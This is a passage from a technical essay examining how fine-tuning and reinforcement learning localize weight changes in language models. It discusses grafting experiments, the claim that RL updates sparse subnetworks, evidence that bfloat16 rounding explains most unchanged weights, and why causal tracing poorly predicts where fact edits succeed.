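The calibration results count against the stronger claim that fine-tuning changed only these weights. On QNLI, the fine-tuned model was badly overconfident and the graft was not, so the changes outside the region must have affected the model's confidence. Those changes barely affected accuracy on familiar examples, but they reduced it on unfamiliar data. When Panigrahi and colleagues tested the QNLI models on two other sets of sentence pairs, the graft was about 5% more accurate than the full fine-tuned model. The study did not include the removal test, so it doesn't show whether the outside changes could perform the task alone.

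A model trained on eight tasks at once made it possible to test whether grafting one task's region affected unrelated tasks. The regions for different tasks barely overlapped, and grafting one mostly helped its own task and a few similar ones. The region for one paraphrase-recognition task also helped with a second, but the second task's region did not help with the first. Grafting the separately chosen regions of several tasks together retained about 70% of the gains on those tasks, and ten further training steps raised this to about 80%.

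Whether a skill has a small graft depends on how the model learned it as well as on the skill. The main experiments used plain gradient descent as the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. With AdamW, which adjusts the step size for each weight, models trained on one task had no small region that worked well as a graft. Such regions did appear with AdamW when training included a penalty on the total movement of the weights, or when the model learned eight tasks together without the penalty.

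### Why reinforcement learning seems to change few weights

Reinforcement learning appeared to confine its changes to part of the network, even though nothing explicitly constrained them. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared public models before and after reinforcement learning. Between 68.5% and 96% of the weights were unchanged, compared with 6 to 15% after supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate given answers. They counted a weight as unchanged if its values before and after training differed by no more than 0.00001.

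The changed weights were spread across nearly all layers and matrices, and the rank of the updates averaged more than 99% of the maximum possible in four models. "Small subnetwork" here means a scattered set of weights, which doesn't necessarily do one job just because its weights changed.

Mukherjee and colleagues then repeated two training runs while allowing only those weights to change. The restricted models did as well as the originals or better. In the run with PRIME, a method that also rewards intermediate steps of reasoning, 90.5% of all weights ended within 0.00001 of their values in the original run. But that figure includes the frozen weights, which match almost by definition. If the run froze 77% of the weights, the share unchanged in the published PRIME model, only about 59% of the weights that were free to move ended within 0.00001 of their original-run values. All of them matched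 within 0.0001, but that tolerance may be too loose, because at a learning rate of 0.000001, which is typical for this kind of training, a weight takes about 100 steps in the same direction to move that far.

The four-network test is uninformative here because Mukherjee and colleagues defined the subnetwork as the weights that changed. Apart from differences below the tolerance, the subnetwork passes automatically.

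A simpler possible explanation for the unchanged weights is rounding. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) repeated the training with 32-bit numbers instead of the 16-bit format bfloat16. The model performed identically, but the weight changes were no longer sparse. This suggests that rounding had hidden small changes to most weights, and that the model didn't need those changes to perform as well.

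Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) explain how this happens in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*. In bfloat16, a change to a weight is usually lost if it is smaller than about 1/256 of the weight. At their learning rate of 0.000003, the Adam optimizer moves a weight by roughly 0.000003 per step, and by at most about 0.00003. Even the largest step is too small to change a weight of 0.01, because the threshold is about 0.00004, but an ordinary step can change a weight of 0.0005, where the threshold is only about 0.000002.

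In five models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, about 99% of the weights had nonzero gradients at each step, yet about 99% of the stored 16-bit values stayed the same. The training software usually keeps a 32-bit copy of the weights, where small steps accumulate until they are large enough to change the 16-bit value. For a weight of 0.01, that takes about 13 typical steps in one direction. Without the 32-bit copy, these small steps are lost. *Full-Weight VLA Fine-Tuning Without an fp32 Master Copy Silently Erases Most Updates* (2026) examines this problem in models that control robots.

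*Sparsity Curse* (2026) reports that the share of changed weights grows as training continues. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) describes 32-bit updates that change nearly every weight but leave about 99% of the 16-bit values sent to other machines unchanged.

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, accept that precision amplifies the sparsity but argue that this effect hides a real bias in where changes occur. They first replaced the fixed tolerance, which treats a weight that doubles from 0.000001 to 0.000002 as unchanged, with a test that detects any change in the stored value. By this test, 36 to 92% of weights were unchanged after reinforcement learning, compared with 0.6 to 18.8% after supervised fine-tuning. Raising the learning rate removed most of the sparsity, as the precision account predicts.

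Their main argument is that separate runs change many of the same weights. They compared five models trained from the same starting point with different data and algorithms. For each pair of runs, they looked at the query weights of one layer that had changed in at least one run. On average, 58% of these had changed in both, compared with 43% expected by chance. Mukherjee and colleagues had found similar agreement. When they changed only the random seed, about 60% of the weights that changed in one run also changed in the other, compared with 37% expected by chance.

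Chance is too weak a baseline for agreement between runs, because all the runs start with the same small weights, and changes show up more easily in small weights. Suppose, for illustration, that half the weights are small and change visibly in 65% of runs, that the other half are large and do so in 8%, and that the changes are otherwise random. About 37% of weights then change visibly in each run, and 59% of those also change in a second run. Weight size alone could therefore produce agreement close to what Mukherjee and colleagues found.

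Zhu and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning mostly avoids *principal weights*, the largest entries in a matrix's best low-rank approximation. They report that training only these weights progressed slowly, whereas training the non-principal weights together with any small principal ones closely followed ordinary training while updating about 70% of the parameters. This fits their account, but principal weights tend to be large, so rounding could also hide their changes and slow training restricted to them. Comparing principal and non-principal weights of equal size in 32-bit precision would separate the two explanations.

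In another experiment, Zhu and colleagues rotated parts of the attention weights in two layers of a 4-billion-parameter model before training, and also reordered the heads in one of those layers. Neither rewrite changed the model's function. After training, they compared which weight positions had changed in this run and in an ordinary run. The overlap fell to chance in the two rewritten layers and stayed high elsewhere. They take this as causal evidence that the structure of the pretrained weights steers the updates. But reordering heads would lower the overlap even if training changed the same heads, and a rotation leaves no one-to-one match between old and new positions. The experiment shows more clearly that a list of changed positions fails the rewrite control, so it can't define a functional module by itself.

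The evidence is strong that precision and small steps explain most of the unchanged weights. It is still plausible that updates are also concentrated in certain locations for other reasons, since Zhu and colleagues found that reinforcement learning disturbs the main directions of each weight matrix less than supervised fine-tuning does. But the number of changed weights is a poor guide to how much else changes in the network. Shenfeld and colleagues trained a small network on digits and clothing, fine-tuned it to tell even digits from odd ones, and measured how much it forgot about clothing. The KL divergence from the original model on the new task explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, compared with 58% for a Fisher-weighted distance and 34% for the sum of absolute weight changes.

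### Where a behavior is computed, altered and changed by training

Even a successful test shows only where training changed the network. The network may compute the behavior elsewhere, and it may be possible to alter the behavior in other places. Suppose that layer 3 of a model adds 2 to the score of "Paris" after "The capital of France is", and that layer 10 adds nothing. Ablation would locate the fact in layer 3. But someone could make the model answer "Rome" by changing layer 10 to add 3 to the score of "Rome". Fine-tuning might instead change layer 6 to erase what layer 3 wrote and add "Rome". The four-network test would then identify layer 6 but would not show where the model had stored "Paris".

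Panigrahi and colleagues found that all three kinds of location differed in one model. Grafting 0.01% of the weights was enough to reproduce the skill when the other weights kept their pretrained values. When they set the other weights to zero instead, even keeping 90% of the network preserved no skill without retraining. The small region contained what fine-tuning had added, but the computation still relied on most of the network. Training only the biases worked almost as well as ordinary fine-tuning, with an accuracy of 87.8% on QNLI, yet grafting only the biases from an ordinary fine-tuned model did not work. This suggests that the model can learn the task through its biases alone, but that ordinary fine-tuning had taught it mainly through other parameters.

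For facts, the best-known evidence comes from *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023), which tested whether causal tracing helps identify the best layer to edit. Causal tracing adds noise to the name of a fact's subject, such as a city, then restores the original activity in one part of the network at a time. If restoring a layer's activity brings back the right answer, the layer appears to hold the fact. Earlier work had used causal tracing to justify editing facts in the middle layers. Hase and colleagues edited facts in many layers and found that the tracing results were almost no help in predicting which layer was best to edit. Edits often succeeded in layers where the fact did not appear to be stored.

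Overwriting a fact may be the wrong test, since a later layer can override the fact without changing its source. Hase and colleagues anticipated this objection and also tried to erase facts, strengthen them and restore them from noisy inputs. Tracing helped predict success in only one of these variants, and even there the choice of layer was a much better predictor. Their result weakens the case for using tracing to predict where edits will work, but it doesn't show that tracing misidentifies where the model normally retrieves a fact.

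Later work suggests that the method of localization matters. In *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024), Guo, Syed and colleagues compared edits to components that look up facts with edits to components chosen mainly for their effect on the output. Edits to the lookup components were more robust when the researchers changed the format of the question or tried to retrain the model on the old fact. An edit's robustness may therefore be better evidence of location than its immediate success.

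The reverse inference, that a function is located where an edit succeeds, is also unsafe. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) searched for the best edit at each of several places in a model. In their example, edits at random places could work as well as training the whole model. Edits therefore need a random-location control as much as grafts do. The swap of "np" and "pd" described earlier avoids part of this problem because it didn't require searching for new output directions.

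The best part of a model to train may differ from the part where the task is located. Chen and colleagues, who predict the important neurons from a brief trial run, report that a trial on 1% of the data guided training better than one on 10%. They also found that predicting further ahead worked better than locating the task in the model after the trial run, by a margin that grew as the tasks became harder.

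Fine-tuning can also leave the original computation in place and change only how the model uses it. Nuti and colleagues cite experiments by Jain and colleagues (2024) on artificial tasks, in which fine-tuning mostly added a "wrapper" around existing abilities. The wrapper usually occupied a small part of the network, and a little more fine-tuning could remove it. In such a case, grafting the wrapper and removing it could both give the expected scores. Training would have changed only the wrapper, but it would be wrong to conclude that the wrapper contains the ability, because the ability existed before training and remains in the rest of the network.
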